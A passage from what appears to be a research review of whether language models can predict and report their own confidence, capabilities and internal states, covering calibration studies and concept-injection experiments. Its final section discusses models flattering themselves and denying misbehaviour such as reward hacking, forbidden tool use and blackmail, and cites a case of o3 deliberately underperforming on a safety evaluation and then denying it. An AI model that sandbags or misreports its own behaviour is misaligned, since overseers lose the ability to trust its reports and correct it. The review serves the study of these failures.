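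A second comparison by Miao and Ungar avoids this last problem. Using runs where the model only rated its confidence, they subtracted the average activations for questions it usually got wrong from those for questions it usually got right. They did the same for low and high stated confidence. The two directions had a cosine similarity of up to +0.26, so the activations in these runs seem to have contained some information about accuracy, which the stated confidence partly followed. When the prompt asked for both a solution and a confidence rating, the similarity fell to as low as −0.63, which means high stated confidence went with much the same shift in activations as low accuracy. Miao and Ungar attribute this to reasoning that contaminates the confidence signal. But they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had written any reasoning, so the cause must be in how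 the model processes the combined request.

They also showed that the confidence direction affects the report. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along it moved the average stated confidence on maths problems from 45% down to 18% or up to 86%, depending on the sign and strength of the steering. They then built a system that reads the accuracy estimate in the acting run and steers the stated confidence in the asking run to match it, which reduced calibration error by a factor of four to seven. This is useful, but the system transfers the estimate between runs, so it would work just as well if the asking run had contained no estimate.

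Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that push stated confidence up. They had two models with three billion weights answer factual questions and then rate their confidence from 0 to 99 in the same conversation. Just before the rating, they compared the model's logits for high and low numbers:

confidence score = average logit of {70, 75, 80, 85, 90, 99} − average logit of {0, 10, 15, 20, 25, 30}.

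Zhao and colleagues then took conversations in which the model had answered wrongly and replaced its answer with the correct one, changing nothing else. They traced which connections inside the model carried the resulting change in the score and found a small circuit in the middle and late layers. It contained less than 0.6% of all connections, but removing it eliminated 74% to 79% of the score. The circuit's components were largely the same for different sets of questions. They conclude that the circuit tends to produce high confidence, largely regardless of whether the answer is correct.

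If that is right, the circuit explains why the reports are too high but not why they fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In signal detection terms, the circuit shifts the criterion, c, while the low AUCs reflect poor sensitivity, d′. The repairs are consistent with this. Intervening on the ten most important components reduced one model's calibration error on a set of obscure factual questions from 0.570 to 0.018, with a Brier score of 0.161. A model that is right 20% of the time and always states 20% would have a calibration error of zero and a Brier score of 0.16. So these two scores alone can't show that the model's confidence after the intervention distinguishes its right answers from its wrong ones.

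Zhao and colleagues searched for the circuit only in conversations where the model was much less confident in an inserted correct answer than in its own wrong one. That pattern looks more like a bad estimate of correctness than a good estimate that the model failed to report.

Kumaran and colleagues propose that stated confidence and token probabilities are two lossy readouts of one richer internal state. They read the activations of Gemma 3 27B at the last token before it answered a multiple-choice question. To get its stated confidence, they separately showed the model its answer and asked for a rating. They used the rescaled probability of the chosen option as its token confidence. The activations explained 27% of the variance in stated confidence beyond what token confidence explained (ΔR² = 0.27), and 45% of the variance in token confidence beyond what stated confidence explained. Once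 the activations were included, neither measure added more than a negligible amount to the prediction of the other.

So each readout loses much of the internal state. But that state predicted whether the answer was correct with an AUC of only 0.59, about the same as token confidence at 0.62. In this model and on these questions, most of the information that stated confidence loses is therefore not about correctness. Cacioli found a higher AUC, 0.837, with a probe on a smaller model of the same family. The two studies do not contradict each other, because Cacioli's best probe read the activations after the answer, and the trivia questions in that study had no answer options. Together they show that the size of the readout fault depends on the task and on which activations the researcher probes.

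Training results give some further evidence of a fault in the readout. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) reports that calibration training mainly refined the late step that turns activations into stated confidence. This lowered stated confidence in wrong answers without lowering it for all answers.

### Reporting readiness to commit

All these explanations assume that a model asked for its confidence is trying to report the probability that it is correct. Kumaran, in the single-author paper, argues that it instead reports how ready it is to stand by its answer. The report could then be fairly accurate, and the error would be in how the questioner interprets it.

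The experiment had two phases. A model first answered a question and rated its confidence, without knowing what came next. Later it saw its answer again and had to decide whether to commit to it, so that a fictitious user would see it, or abstain and say "I don't know". Kumaran then measured how well the earlier rating predicted each outcome:

decision–truth gap = AUC for committing or abstaining − AUC for correctness.

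Models' stated confidence predicted what they would do with an answer better than it predicted whether the answer was right. When models without reasoning rated their confidence on a ten-step verbal scale, this gap was positive in all eight combinations of model and question set, ranging from 0.05 to 0.26. For their token confidence, the gap was close to zero. Models with reasoning showed a similar gap for stated confidence, with a median of 0.16.

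This gap can arise even if the rating is an ordinary estimate of correctness. If the model commits to an answer whenever its estimate exceeds some threshold, the estimate will predict that decision better than it predicts whether the answer is correct, because the decision depends on the estimate. Kumaran therefore removed from each rating the part that token confidence could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUC 0.49). Kumaran argues that if the rating were only an estimate of correctness, the remainder would be error and should have predicted neither.

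That holds only if the error affects the rating and not the decision. Suppose the rating is C = T + E, where T is the evidence that token confidence also reflects and E is an error unrelated to correctness. If the model abstains whenever C is low, E affects the decision too. Once T is removed, the rest of the rating predicts abstention but not correctness, as Kumaran found. The commitment account has the same form, with a readiness to commit in place of E. So the analysis shows that the rating and the decision share a component unrelated to correctness, but not whether that component is a mistaken estimate of correctness or a separate tendency to commit. If it is a mistaken estimate, the model has an inaccurate self-prediction and reports it faithfully.

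Evidence from inside the models gives the commitment account some support. In Gemma 4 31B, a probe on the activations just after the answer predicted whether the model would later abstain with an AUC of 0.94, before the model had seen any mention of abstaining. A probe for correctness reached only 0.66, and the two probes' directions were at right angles. Along the abstention direction, the answers formed two clusters. The smaller held 15.7% of the answers, close to the 15.3% on which the model later abstained. This looks more like a decision already made than a graded probability, though a probe trained to separate two classes tends to widen the gap between them. Steering along the part of the stated-confidence direction that was unrelated to token confidence also changed how often the model abstained.

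If stated confidence is a report of readiness to commit, the questioner has misunderstood it. The report still loses information, since the probe predicted the decision better than all the confidence measures combined, by about 0.12.

A researcher might be able to distinguish the two accounts by telling the model, before it rates its confidence, that a wrong answer will do great harm or none at all. The stakes don't affect the probability that the answer is correct, so a pure estimate of correctness should not change, but a report of readiness to commit should fall as errors become more harmful. Kumaran varied how cautiously the decision prompt was worded, and the gap remained, but the models had already given their ratings by then.

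### Reading the estimate from choices

Animals can't state a probability, so researchers who study their confidence offer them a choice, such as waiting for an uncertain reward or giving up and starting again. The same method works for language models and avoids their habits with numbers. Suppose a model gains $1 for a correct answer, loses L dollars for a wrong one, and can decline at no cost. If it wants to maximise its average gain and thinks it has a probability p of being right, it should answer when

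p − (1 − p)L > 0, which means p > L / (1 + L).

A model that answers when the penalty is $3 but declines when it is $4 behaves as if p were between 0.75 and 0.80.

Kumaran and colleagues first had GPT-4o answer 1,000 four-option questions, and it got 63.7% right. They then added an option to abstain and warned the model that some questions might have no correct answer. It abstained on 56.6% of the questions and got 69.1% of the rest right, a gain of about five percentage points. If it was equally accurate on those remaining questions in the first round, it had correctly answered about 60% of the ones it later declined. Its decisions to abstain therefore contained some information about whether its answers would be correct, but not much.

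In a further test, they told the model to judge silently how likely its answer was to be correct and to delegate to an all-knowing adviser when that probability was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. GPT-4o delegated more often as the threshold rose, and also when its token confidence was low, but it did not apply the rule as stated. When its token confidence was 80%, it delegated half the time at a threshold of 46%. That choice could equally reflect an estimate of 46% or a higher estimate combined with a strong reluctance to risk an error.

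Choices therefore have their own readout, which can also distort the estimate. In this experiment, that readout also depended on the prompt's wording. Gemma 3 27B hardly delegated when given GPT-4o's prompt, so the researchers had to try 20 paraphrases and pick the one that worked best.

Steering provides better evidence that an internal confidence state drives the choices. When Kumaran and colleagues steered Gemma 3 27B from low to high confidence, its abstention rate fell from 66.5% to 7.0%. Its accuracy on the questions it answered fell only from 59.2% to 53.7%, even though it answered nearly three times as many. This small drop in accuracy matches the weak link between the internal state and correctness.

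Stated confidence helped predict abstention in all four models tested, even after controlling for token confidence and question difficulty. A report can therefore be a poor guide to the truth and still help predict the model's later behaviour.

### Predicting success before trying

In the studies of confidence so far, the model has usually seen its answer, or at least the options. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to predict their success before they attempted a task, which is closer to what a developer wants from a self-prediction. In the first experiment, models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta estimated their chance of solving each of 1,140 Python programming tasks and attempted the tasks separately. The researchers switched off reasoning so that the models couldn't solve the task before giving the estimate.

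Every model overestimated its success rate. Most were still better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail, but larger and newer models were generally no better at this. Anthropic's Claude models were the exception, becoming less overconfident and somewhat better at making this distinction from one version to the next.

As with the exam subjects in Blandfort and Pawar's study, an AUC above 0.5 here does not have to come from self-knowledge, because some tasks are hard for every model. Cross-prediction could test for this.

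In the second experiment, a model received nine job offers in a row, each for one programming task. For each offer, it estimated its probability of success, then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it earned $1 for success or lost $1 for failure, and it learned the result before the next offer. Barkan and colleagues picked the tasks so that the model could solve half of them. A model that accepted every offer would therefore break even on average, and a perfect predictor would earn an average of 50 cents per offer.

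The models made roughly the decisions that would maximise their expected utility if their stated probabilities were correct. They accepted too many jobs because those probabilities were too high. On the face of it, this points to inaccurate self-prediction, since the models acted on the same probabilities they reported. If they had held a better estimate but failed to put it into words, they could have used it to choose better jobs.

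The weakness in this argument is that the model stated its probability and made its choice in the same exchange. A model that has just written "90%" may accept the job because of that number, as the stated intentions in Kocielnik and colleagues' study seem to have influenced later behaviour in the same conversation. The agreement would then not show what the model would have chosen if it had not been asked for a probability.

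In some models, experience changed decisions more than stated confidence. By the fifth offer, Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half the jobs, and its profits had risen, but its stated probabilities had fallen much less. GPT-4.1 hardly changed its acceptance rate and continued to make almost no profit. Barkan and colleagues attribute the difference between Sonnet's choices and its words to risk aversion. Its internal estimate may instead have fallen further than its stated probabilities, which would be a faulty readout. A single fixed penalty cannot separate these explanations, since a lower estimate and greater risk aversion both lead a model to decline. In either case, Sonnet became more cautious in general but no better at picking out the jobs it could do.

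More information about the task did not reliably help either. In the third experiment, ten models worked on 500 multi-step software repairs and estimated their chance of success after each step. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked. Only four of the ten models distinguished their successes from their failures significantly better at the end than at the start, and reasoning models did no better than non-reasoning ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, so newer ones may do better.

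A researcher could test whether a model's choices reflect an estimate that its stated probabilities leave out by offering it the same jobs at several penalties and asking in separate conversations how likely it is to succeed at each job. A general aversion to loss would make the model more selective at every penalty without changing which jobs it preferred. If the order in which it gave up jobs as the penalty rose predicted its successes better than its stated probabilities did, the model would have to contain information missing from those probabilities.

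## Reports of states that experimenters have planted

In the studies described so far, researchers had to determine what a model's activations contained before they could judge its report. They usually relied on a probe, which can miss information or compute the answer itself. Concept injection avoids this problem. The researcher finds the direction that represents a known concept, such as bread, steers the model along it and asks whether the model notices anything. Because the researcher put the concept there, uncertainty about the model's true state can't explain a wrong report.

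Concept injection also removes clues in the text, because the text is the same with and without the injection. In other experiments, models may rely on such clues. Singh and colleagues re-examined experiments in which models learned, from examples in the prompt, to predict labels computed from their own activations. On one set of labels, classifiers that saw only the input embeddings did as well as the models. On labels unrelated to the meaning of the text, the models did little better than they would have by always guessing the most common label.

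The injection ensures that the activations represent bread, but the model has to compute for itself that bread is out of place. A model that denies an injection may not have computed this, or it may have done so and failed to report it.

### Asking a model what it notices

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey tested nine Claude models from Anthropic. To find the direction for a word, he recorded a model's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about bread" and subtracted its average activations for other words. He then told the model that he would inject a "thought" on half the trials, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about. To inject a thought, he added the word's direction to the model's activations from just before this question through the end of its answer.

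An answer counted as a success only if it was coherent, named the concept, and contained a claim of detection before the first mention of the concept. The last condition matters because a model tends to talk about an injected concept, and might otherwise infer the injection from its own words.

Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 did best. Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. None of the released models claimed to detect an injection in 100 trials without one. Some versions that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals made many false claims. Base models falsely claimed injections at least as often as they correctly identified real ones.

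Lindsey tested two simpler explanations. The first was that steering makes a model say "yes" to anything, but the same injections did not produce more "yes" answers to unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no". The second was that the model claims a detection as an excuse to talk about the concept. It still succeeded on 18% of trials when he invited it to discuss any concept it liked if it detected nothing.

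In some failures, the injected concept affected the model's wording but not its report. After an injection of "ocean", the model denied detecting anything and added that the ocean remained calm. The concept clearly reached the output, so either the model never registered it as out of place or something overrode that information. Success also depended on explaining the experiment to the model. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, just 2 of 50 answers suggested that it had recognised the injection.

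### Asking whether the model meant what it said

Another of Lindsey's experiments comes closer to self-prediction, because it concerns what the model would have said. He showed a model a sentence, asked for the word that came to mind, and then put an unrelated word, such as "bread", in its reply. In the next turn he asked whether the model had meant to say that. It usually said the word was an accident.

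The model could reach this answer by rereading the text and judging how likely it was to say "bread", or by drawing on its earlier activations, which contained information about what it was going to say. To find out whether it used those activations, Lindsey injected the concept "bread" while the model read the sentence, before the word appeared in its reply. Opus 4.1 then disowned the word less often, and sometimes invented a reason for choosing it. Injecting an unrelated concept was less effective, and injecting "bread" only after the reply did not have the same effect.

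The text was the same throughout, so the model's answer must depend partly on its earlier activations. The readout worked here, but the estimate was wrong because the experimenter had planted a false record of what the model was about to say. The effect was strongest for injections at a layer slightly over halfway through Opus 4.1, where the model rarely detected injected thoughts. Lindsey concludes that the two kinds of report rely on different mechanisms.

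### Injecting a concept into stored context

In Lindsey's main experiment, the steering is still active while the model answers, so it can act directly on the words of the report. Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Introspection*, removed this possibility. They used Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, an open model with 64 layers. Like other language models, it stores some results of its computation for each token, called keys and values, so that later tokens can draw on them through attention. The experiment has four steps:

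1. The researchers steer layers 21 to 42 while the model processes an opening message and a fixed reply. The model stores the resulting keys and values.
2. They switch off the steering.
3. They add a second message asking whether the model detects an injected thought in its previous message, and begin its answer with "The answer is".
4. They read the probabilities of "yes" and "no" as the next word.

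The researchers choose all the text up to that point, so the model cannot infer the injection from its own words. Any effect must come through the stored keys and values.

With this prompt, the average probability of "yes" was 0.2% without an injection and 0.3% with one. An evaluator who saw only the answers would conclude that the model had not detected the injection. However, the logit lens showed a difference between runs with and without an injection, starting around layer 48, several layers after the steered ones. The difference peaked around layers 58 to 62, where the probability of "yes" approached 100% after an injection, and then shrank sharply in the last two or three layers.

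Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, found a similar rise and fall in two much larger open models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B, on trials where the models answered "no". On ordinary questions whose answer was "no", injections instead lowered the odds of "yes", so the rise is not a general effect of steering.

This looks like a faulty readout, like the one in Villuri and colleagues' logic experiment. But a "yes" at layer 60 may be a provisional result that the remaining layers would normally revise. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not intervene on the last layers, so they could not establish why the signal fades. They suggest that training may have taught the model to deny unusual abilities, or that the model defaults to "no" on unfamiliar questions.

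### More than a willingness to say "yes"

They then added a document to the opening message. It explained how stored keys and values make earlier states available to later processing, and it quoted the abstract of Lindsey's paper. The probability of "yes" after an injection rose to 39.9%, while the probability without one rose only to 0.8%.

The document might have made the model more likely to say "yes" on both kinds of trial, rather than better at telling them apart. The table gives the sensitivity, d′, and the response criterion, c, to separate these two effects.

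| Prompt | "Yes" with injection | "Yes" without injection | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 0.3% | 0.2% | 0.13 | 2.81 |
| Explanatory document | 39.9% | 0.8% | 2.15 | 1.33 |

The fall in c means that the model became more biased towards saying "yes". But if only this bias had changed, d′ would have stayed at 0.13, and the model would have said "yes" about 35% of the time without an injection. Both values of d′ are approximate, because the percentages are probabilities averaged over nine concepts and ten versions of each direction, not counts of answers. Rounding alone could put the first d′ anywhere from 0 to about 0.27, but it hardly affects the second.

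Part of the improvement may come from better information inside the model. In a separate test, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues asked the model to pick the injected concept from a numbered list, shuffled between trials, and read its choice at layer 62. The mutual information between the injected and chosen concepts was 0.61 bits without the document and 1.05 bits with it, out of a possible 3.17. The model read the document while the steering was on, so the document could affect both what the model stored and how it later answered. Meaningless text of the same length helped much less, so the document's length doesn't explain the result.

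Other controls also count against a general bias towards "yes". With the same description of the experiment, injections moved the answers to clear-cut factual questions by less than 0.2 percentage points. Answers to questions that the model often gets wrong, such as whether snakes have eyelids, moved by up to 25.8 points. In a comparison across 16 prompts, injecting concepts raised the probability of "yes" by 21.1 points on average, while injecting random directions of the same size raised it by 0.24.

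The same document had the opposite effect on Llama-3.3-70B. Accuracy, averaged over trials with and without an injection, fell from 75.2% to 37.9%, mainly because the model now said "yes" on about 97% of the trials without one. This implies it said "yes" on only about 73% of the trials with an injection, which makes d′ negative. A lower threshold for saying "yes" could not have produced this reversal. A prompt that brings out a hidden report in one model can therefore make another model's reports much less accurate.

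The wording of the question also had a large effect. When the researchers asked Qwen whether some concept seemed particularly salient, its accuracy was between 68% and 84%, even without the explanatory document. But a model could answer this question from the concept's prominence, without recognising that anything was wrong. Qwen did about as well when the prompt falsely said the researchers had fine-tuned its weights, which suggests it could not tell what they had done.

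### The circuit behind a default "no"

In *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026) traced how an injection changes the model's answer, mostly in Gemma 3 27B. They injected 500 concepts at layer 37 of 62 and divided the model's later computation into features, components that each respond to a particular pattern in the activations. In their main setting, the model detected about 39% of injections and gave no false alarms.

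They found a two-stage circuit. In the layers just after the injection, a great many "evidence carrier" features respond to disturbances, each in its own direction. These features suppress "gate" features in later layers, which normally promote the answer "no". If the suppression is strong enough, the model can answer "yes".

Macar and colleagues tested this by resetting the strongest gates to their values from runs without an injection, which cut detection from 39.5% to 10.1%. Copying the gates' values from injected runs into ordinary runs produced false detections in up to 25.1% of cases. The gates had less effect on whether the model could name the concept. When the researchers supplied the words "Yes, I detect an injected thought", the model named the right concept 57.7% of the time, and resetting the gates lowered this to 46.2%.

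A single direction that promotes "yes" cannot fully explain detection. If it did, steering along the opposite direction should not trigger detection as well. The researchers took pairs of easily detected concepts and steered along the difference between the two, first one way and then the other. Both ways triggered detection for 23.3% of pairs.

For concepts the model rarely detected, the evidence carriers still suppressed the gates, though less strongly. The activations contained evidence of the disturbance, but this evidence was too weak to overcome the default "no". Whether these misses count as faulty readouts or missing estimates depends on whether one uses the broad or narrow definition of an internal estimate.

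Gemma's base model said "yes" about 42% of the time without an injection and about as often with one. To find out when models learn to tell the two kinds of trial apart, Macar and colleagues tested another model, OLMo 3.1 32B, at successive stages of training. It could not do so after fine-tuning on example replies. The ability first appeared after direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of replies to favour the better one. In further experiments, training on only the better replies did not produce it, and neither did training on shuffled preferences. The subject of the replies mattered little. The researchers do not know why this kind of training produces the ability.

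Later training also seems to suppress accurate reports. Macar and colleagues suspect that models learn to deny having thoughts or internal states as part of learning to refuse requests. When they weakened a model's general tendency to refuse, it reported injections much more often, with a smaller rise in false alarms. The gates kept working, so the tendency to refuse appears to be a separate obstacle.

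### Detecting a disturbance without knowing its content

A model can correctly report that a concept was injected without identifying the concept. Lederman and Mahowald injected 821 concepts into two models, Qwen and Llama. At the layer where detection was highest, Qwen detected 53.9% of injections and Llama 31.7%, counting only answers coherent enough to judge. Neither model reported an injection in the few dozen trials without one. The rate of correct identification never exceeded 14% at any layer in either model.

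The wrong guesses had little to do with the injected concepts. Qwen named a wrong concept 4,733 times, and 74.8% of those guesses were "apple". "Apple" was also Llama's most common wrong guess. The models' other guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant and common words. If the models had partial access to the injected concept, their mistakes would probably resemble it more closely.

Two further experiments separated detection from identification. In the first, the researchers wrote the injected concept's name into the conversation as the model's reply to the instructions, which raised identification more than detection at every layer. In the second, they stopped steering Qwen before it began to answer. Its detection rate hardly changed, but at later injection layers it mentioned the right concept much less often. Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects a disturbance internally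 and names the right concept only because steering makes it likely to talk about that concept.

Pearson-Vogel and colleagues' model could pick some concepts from a list after the steering had stopped, which seems to contradict this. Lederman and Mahowald reply that the effects of an injection can persist without the model recognising them, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their test cannot rule this out. In their experiment, the mutual information was highest for a prompt on which the model's yes-or-no detection was at chance. Macar and colleagues also found that detection and identification depend on largely separate mechanisms. So a model that reports "Yes, I detect a thought about apples" may be right that it detected a thought but have confabulated the subject.

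Even the detection may be less specific than it sounds. Lederman and Mahowald also asked their models whether another model had received an injection. At many injection layers, the models said "yes" to this question as often as to the one about themselves, which points to a bias created by the prompt. At layers where the rates differed, injected models still accepted some absurd claims. At one setting, Qwen said 29% of the time that the researcher had made it feel as though it had hands. It claimed an injection more often than that, so the bias explains only part of the effect.

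Singh and colleagues asked whether models can tell an injection from any other unusual state. They added trials in which the prompt pushed the model towards a concept without an injection. Four open models often mistook these trials for injections, even when told to distinguish the two. This suggests that the models detect that something is unusual, but not where it came from. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues point out that a manipulative prompt changes the activations too, so a model might have access to the disturbance and be wrong only about its source.

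### How many layers a report needs

Hahami, Sinha and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting the Disturbance*, studied a smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B. The model seemed to detect 97.3% of strong injections at the first layer, after a correction for its usual preference for "no". But the same injections pushed it toward "yes" about as much on control questions, such as whether humans can breathe underwater without equipment. The logit of "yes" rose relative to that of "no" by 3.19 for the question about injection and by 3.22 for the controls, so these results give no evidence of detection.

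A different task gave better results. Hahami and colleagues showed the model ten numbered sentences, injected a concept into one of them and asked which sentence it was. A bias towards "yes" can't improve accuracy on this task. The model was right up to 88% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing, but only when they injected the concept in the first few layers. From about layer 11 on, its accuracy was no better than chance.

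To explain this, they followed the signal through the model's 32 layers in a version of the test with five sentences. After an injection at layer 2, attention at layer 3 already shifted most strongly towards the right sentence. The answer took longer to form. With the logit lens, the right number ranked first in 28% of cases at layer 4, 60% at layer 12 and 72% at layer 20. Meanwhile, the disturbance faded as the layers brought the activations back towards normal. A concept injected late therefore leaves too few layers to turn the signal into an answer. The unfaithful adapters in Atkinson and colleagues' experiment, whose influence on choices peaked late, may have had a similar problem.

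The number of layers needed probably varies with the model and the task. Gemma detected injections well at layer 37, which left 25 layers for the answer. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) also reports successful localisation in three models with 4 to 12 billion weights, which had to pick the injected token from ten candidates. Accuracy was low when the concept's word was written into the text without an injection, so the models were not simply picking out a word.

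Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026), in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, compared a model's answers with a probe's on the same injections. They used nine sentences and versions of OLMo 3 32B from different points in its pretraining. They made the injections at the first layer, at four times the size of a typical activation.

| Stage of training | Probe's accuracy | Model's accuracy |
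|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% (chance) |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

If the errors are spread evenly over the wrong sentences, the readout loses about 3.0 of the possible 3.17 bits early in training, but only about 0.7 in the released base model. So a probe could find the location in the activations long before the model could report it. But the probe learned from 288 labelled trials, while the model had no examples. The probe even scored 37.2% on a network with random weights, compared with 11.3% for shuffled labels. An injection leaves such an obvious trace that a model may be able to report its location with little ability to inspect anything else.

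A base model's success on this task seems to conflict with the finding that detection requires later training. Rubin and colleagues note that the tasks differ, since theirs forces the model to choose a sentence and so leaves no default "no" to overcome. The injection site also matters. At the same strength, the base model located 89.6% of injections made at the first layer but only 37.7% of those made at layer 6. A low score on one version of the test is therefore weak evidence that a model cannot report a disturbance at all.

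### From planted states to self-prediction

Concept injection tests whether a model can report a state that the experimenter supplies. It does not test whether the model forms good estimates of its future behaviour. A model that detected every injected concept might still be unable to predict how often it gives way to insistent users, because it would have to produce that estimate itself.

In a side experiment, Pearson-Vogel and colleagues planted something closer to a behavioural tendency. They injected a direction that captured the difference between Qwen and a version of it that fine-tuning had made broadly misaligned. On average, this raised the probability of "yes" by 2.0 percentage points for questions about the injection, but by 16.6 points for ambiguous control questions such as whether pineapple belongs on pizza. The researchers do not count this preliminary result as detection.

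Ordinary self-prediction may also rely on a different mechanism for reading internal states. The circuit in Gemma responds to disturbances, but an estimate that a model forms normally while answering a question may not cause one, and may be much weaker than an injected concept. Performance on injection tests, whether good or poor, therefore doesn't establish whether a model can report its ordinary estimates.

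But the tests do show that a model can confidently answer "no" even when contrary information is present a few layers earlier. The models that reported zeros in Blandfort and Pawar's study might likewise have had a better estimate internally, and only examining their activations while they were being asked could rule that out.

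## Withheld and flattering self-reports

Developers train assistants to present themselves as helpful and harmless, and a model that says it would misuse a tool or lie to a user contradicts that presentation. Its answer to such a question may therefore differ from any estimate it has of its own behaviour. Training may have given the model a fixed response, such as "I would never do that", which it produces whatever its activations contain. Training may instead have set a high threshold, so that the model reports a bad behaviour only when it is almost certain of it. Or the model may be deceiving deliberately, giving an answer that differs from its estimate because the false answer serves some end.

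Each of these causes should respond to a different change by the questioner. Habitual denial should stop when the wording no longer triggers it. A high threshold for admission should drop when denial carries a larger penalty than admission, and the extra admissions should be informative. Deliberate deception should depend on what the answer will be used for. But a model can also deny everything out of habit without having any estimate to report.

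At least one documented case looks like deliberate deception, though most evidence about self-reports is harder to classify. Schoen and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o3 strategically underperformed on a fictional safety evaluation and then denied it when asked (cited in Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025, *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*).

### Free and forced answers

Psychologists separate what people know from what they are willing to say. Koriat and Goldsmith (1996), in *Monitoring and Control Processes in the Strategic Regulation of Memory Accuracy*, had people answer every question in a general-knowledge test, guessing if necessary, and rate their confidence in each answer. They then took the test again and could leave questions blank. They won money for right answers and lost money for wrong ones.

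In Koriat and Goldsmith's account, a person first estimates the probability that an answer is correct and then volunteers it only if the probability exceeds a threshold. The best threshold rises with the penalty for a wrong answer, as in the tests where models could decline to answer. It is 50% when the penalty equals the reward for a right answer and 91% when the penalty is ten times the reward. As this account predicts, participants' decisions to answer followed their confidence closely, and heavier penalties led to fewer but more accurate answers.

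Suppose someone who is allowed to skip questions answers 40 out of 100 and gets 32 right, then gets 50 right when forced to answer all of them. If their first 40 answers stay the same, they got 18 of the 60 skipped questions right. Whether these reflect knowledge depends on how easy the answers are to guess. With four options per question, pure guessing would produce about 15 correct answers out of 60, so almost nothing was withheld. With open-ended questions, 18 correct answers would be strong evidence of withheld knowledge.

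### Answers about "you"

In six of Blandfort and Pawar's evaluations, a high rate means misbehaviour. On these, models gave themselves rates that were on average 0.15 lower than the rates they gave capable AI agents in general (95% interval 0.11 to 0.19). The difference was 0.09 (0.07 to 0.12) when the models could see the exact items. On Capability, where a high rate is flattering, models gave themselves higher rates than other agents, so they don't simply give themselves lower numbers on every evaluation. Blandfort and Pawar added this analysis after seeing the test results and present it as descriptive.

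The first two columns of figures in the table show the average predicted rate minus the average measured rate. The last two show how the model's answers correlated with its behaviour when it stated its own rate and when it chose between two situations. All the questions gave only descriptions of the situations.

| Evaluation | Error in level, itself | Error in level, agents in general | Correlation, stated rate | Correlation, forced choice |
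|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | −0.08 | +0.05 | +0.03 | +0.20 |
| Reward hacking | −0.02 | +0.31 | +0.02 | +0.06 |
| Forbidden airline bookings | −0.12 | −0.05 | +0.01 | +0.13 |
| PropensityBench | −0.42 | −0.35 | 0.00 | +0.21 |
| MASK | −0.34 | −0.19 | +0.08 | +0.35 |
| Agentic misalignment | −0.33 | −0.17 | +0.19 | +0.26 |
| Capability | −0.08 | −0.15 | +0.06 | +0.29 |

A flattering shift can make an answer more accurate. On reward hacking, models greatly overestimated how often agents in general misbehave, so the shift brought their answers about themselves almost to the right level. The shift also doesn't prove that a model is withholding a more accurate self-prediction. People often sincerely believe that they are better than average, and a model might likewise have learned from its training data that it behaves better than other agents. Its report would then faithfully express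 a wrong self-prediction.

Several details suggest that the denials are habitual, though. On PropensityBench, every model denied in every condition that it would use a forbidden tool. When Blandfort and Pawar asked the six smaller models about one another by name, the models gave the same denial for each, so they were not just protecting themselves. Their answers about agents in general were more varied. They may therefore habitually deny misbehaviour whenever a question names a particular model. Claude Sonnet 4 did give varied answers about the same named models, so the question itself didn't force a denial.

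Models also denied the behaviour more when the question made it sound worse. When asked about reward hacking in general terms, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite predicted an average rate of 75% for itself. It predicted 0% after a description of the test made clear that this meant picking a wrong answer to earn points. DeepSeek V4 Flash's prediction fell from 44% to 8%. The correlation between predictions and behaviour fell by 0.09 on average in the four models where a comparison was possible, whereas it should have risen if the description had corrected a misunderstanding.

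### Choices that admit nothing

A paired comparison forces a model to choose between two situations, so the model can answer without admitting to any particular rate. On PropensityBench, these comparisons recovered some signal (a correlation of +0.21) where the stated rates had none.

Forced choices raised the correlation even on Capability, where models have nothing to confess, which suggests that reluctance to admit things isn't the only obstacle. Comparing two situations may also be easier than estimating a rate. The results fit reluctance better when models saw the exact items. Forced choices then raised the correlation from +0.06 to +0.32 on PropensityBench and from +0.20 to +0.47 on MASK, but lowered it from +0.43 to +0.09 on Capability. The exception was agentic misalignment, which includes blackmail, where the correlation fell from +0.18 to +0.03.

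The recovered signal may not be self-knowledge either. On PropensityBench, rates for agents in general, based on the same descriptions, correlated with a model's behaviour at +0.26, slightly better than its forced choices about itself did. Blandfort and Pawar conclude that the signal hidden by denial is probably about AI assistants in general.

Paired comparisons also differ from Koriat and Goldsmith's forced test because they change the question. Keeping the question and pushing the model to give a rate above zero would be closer to their method. Blandfort and Pawar tried this by discouraging zeros or suggesting a typical rate as a starting point. The more non-zero rates they obtained, the worse the predictions became. If a high threshold had been hiding good estimates, the extra non-zero rates should have improved the predictions.

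When asked about sycophancy, some models rated themselves firmest on the subjects where they gave way most. Reversing the order of their ratings, with the direction learned from other conditions, made some of them more accurate. Blandfort and Pawar take this as a sign that the models have information that is distorted when they report it. But a model that was wrong about where it is firm, and had no better estimate, would show the same pattern.

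### Giving the model cover

Survey researchers use the list experiment to ask about embarrassing behaviour. They show some people a list of harmless behaviours and others the same list with the sensitive one added, and ask only how many apply. Then

estimated rate = average count with the sensitive item − average count without it.

If the averages are 2.4 and 2.0, about 40% of people engage in the behaviour, although none of them has individually admitted it.

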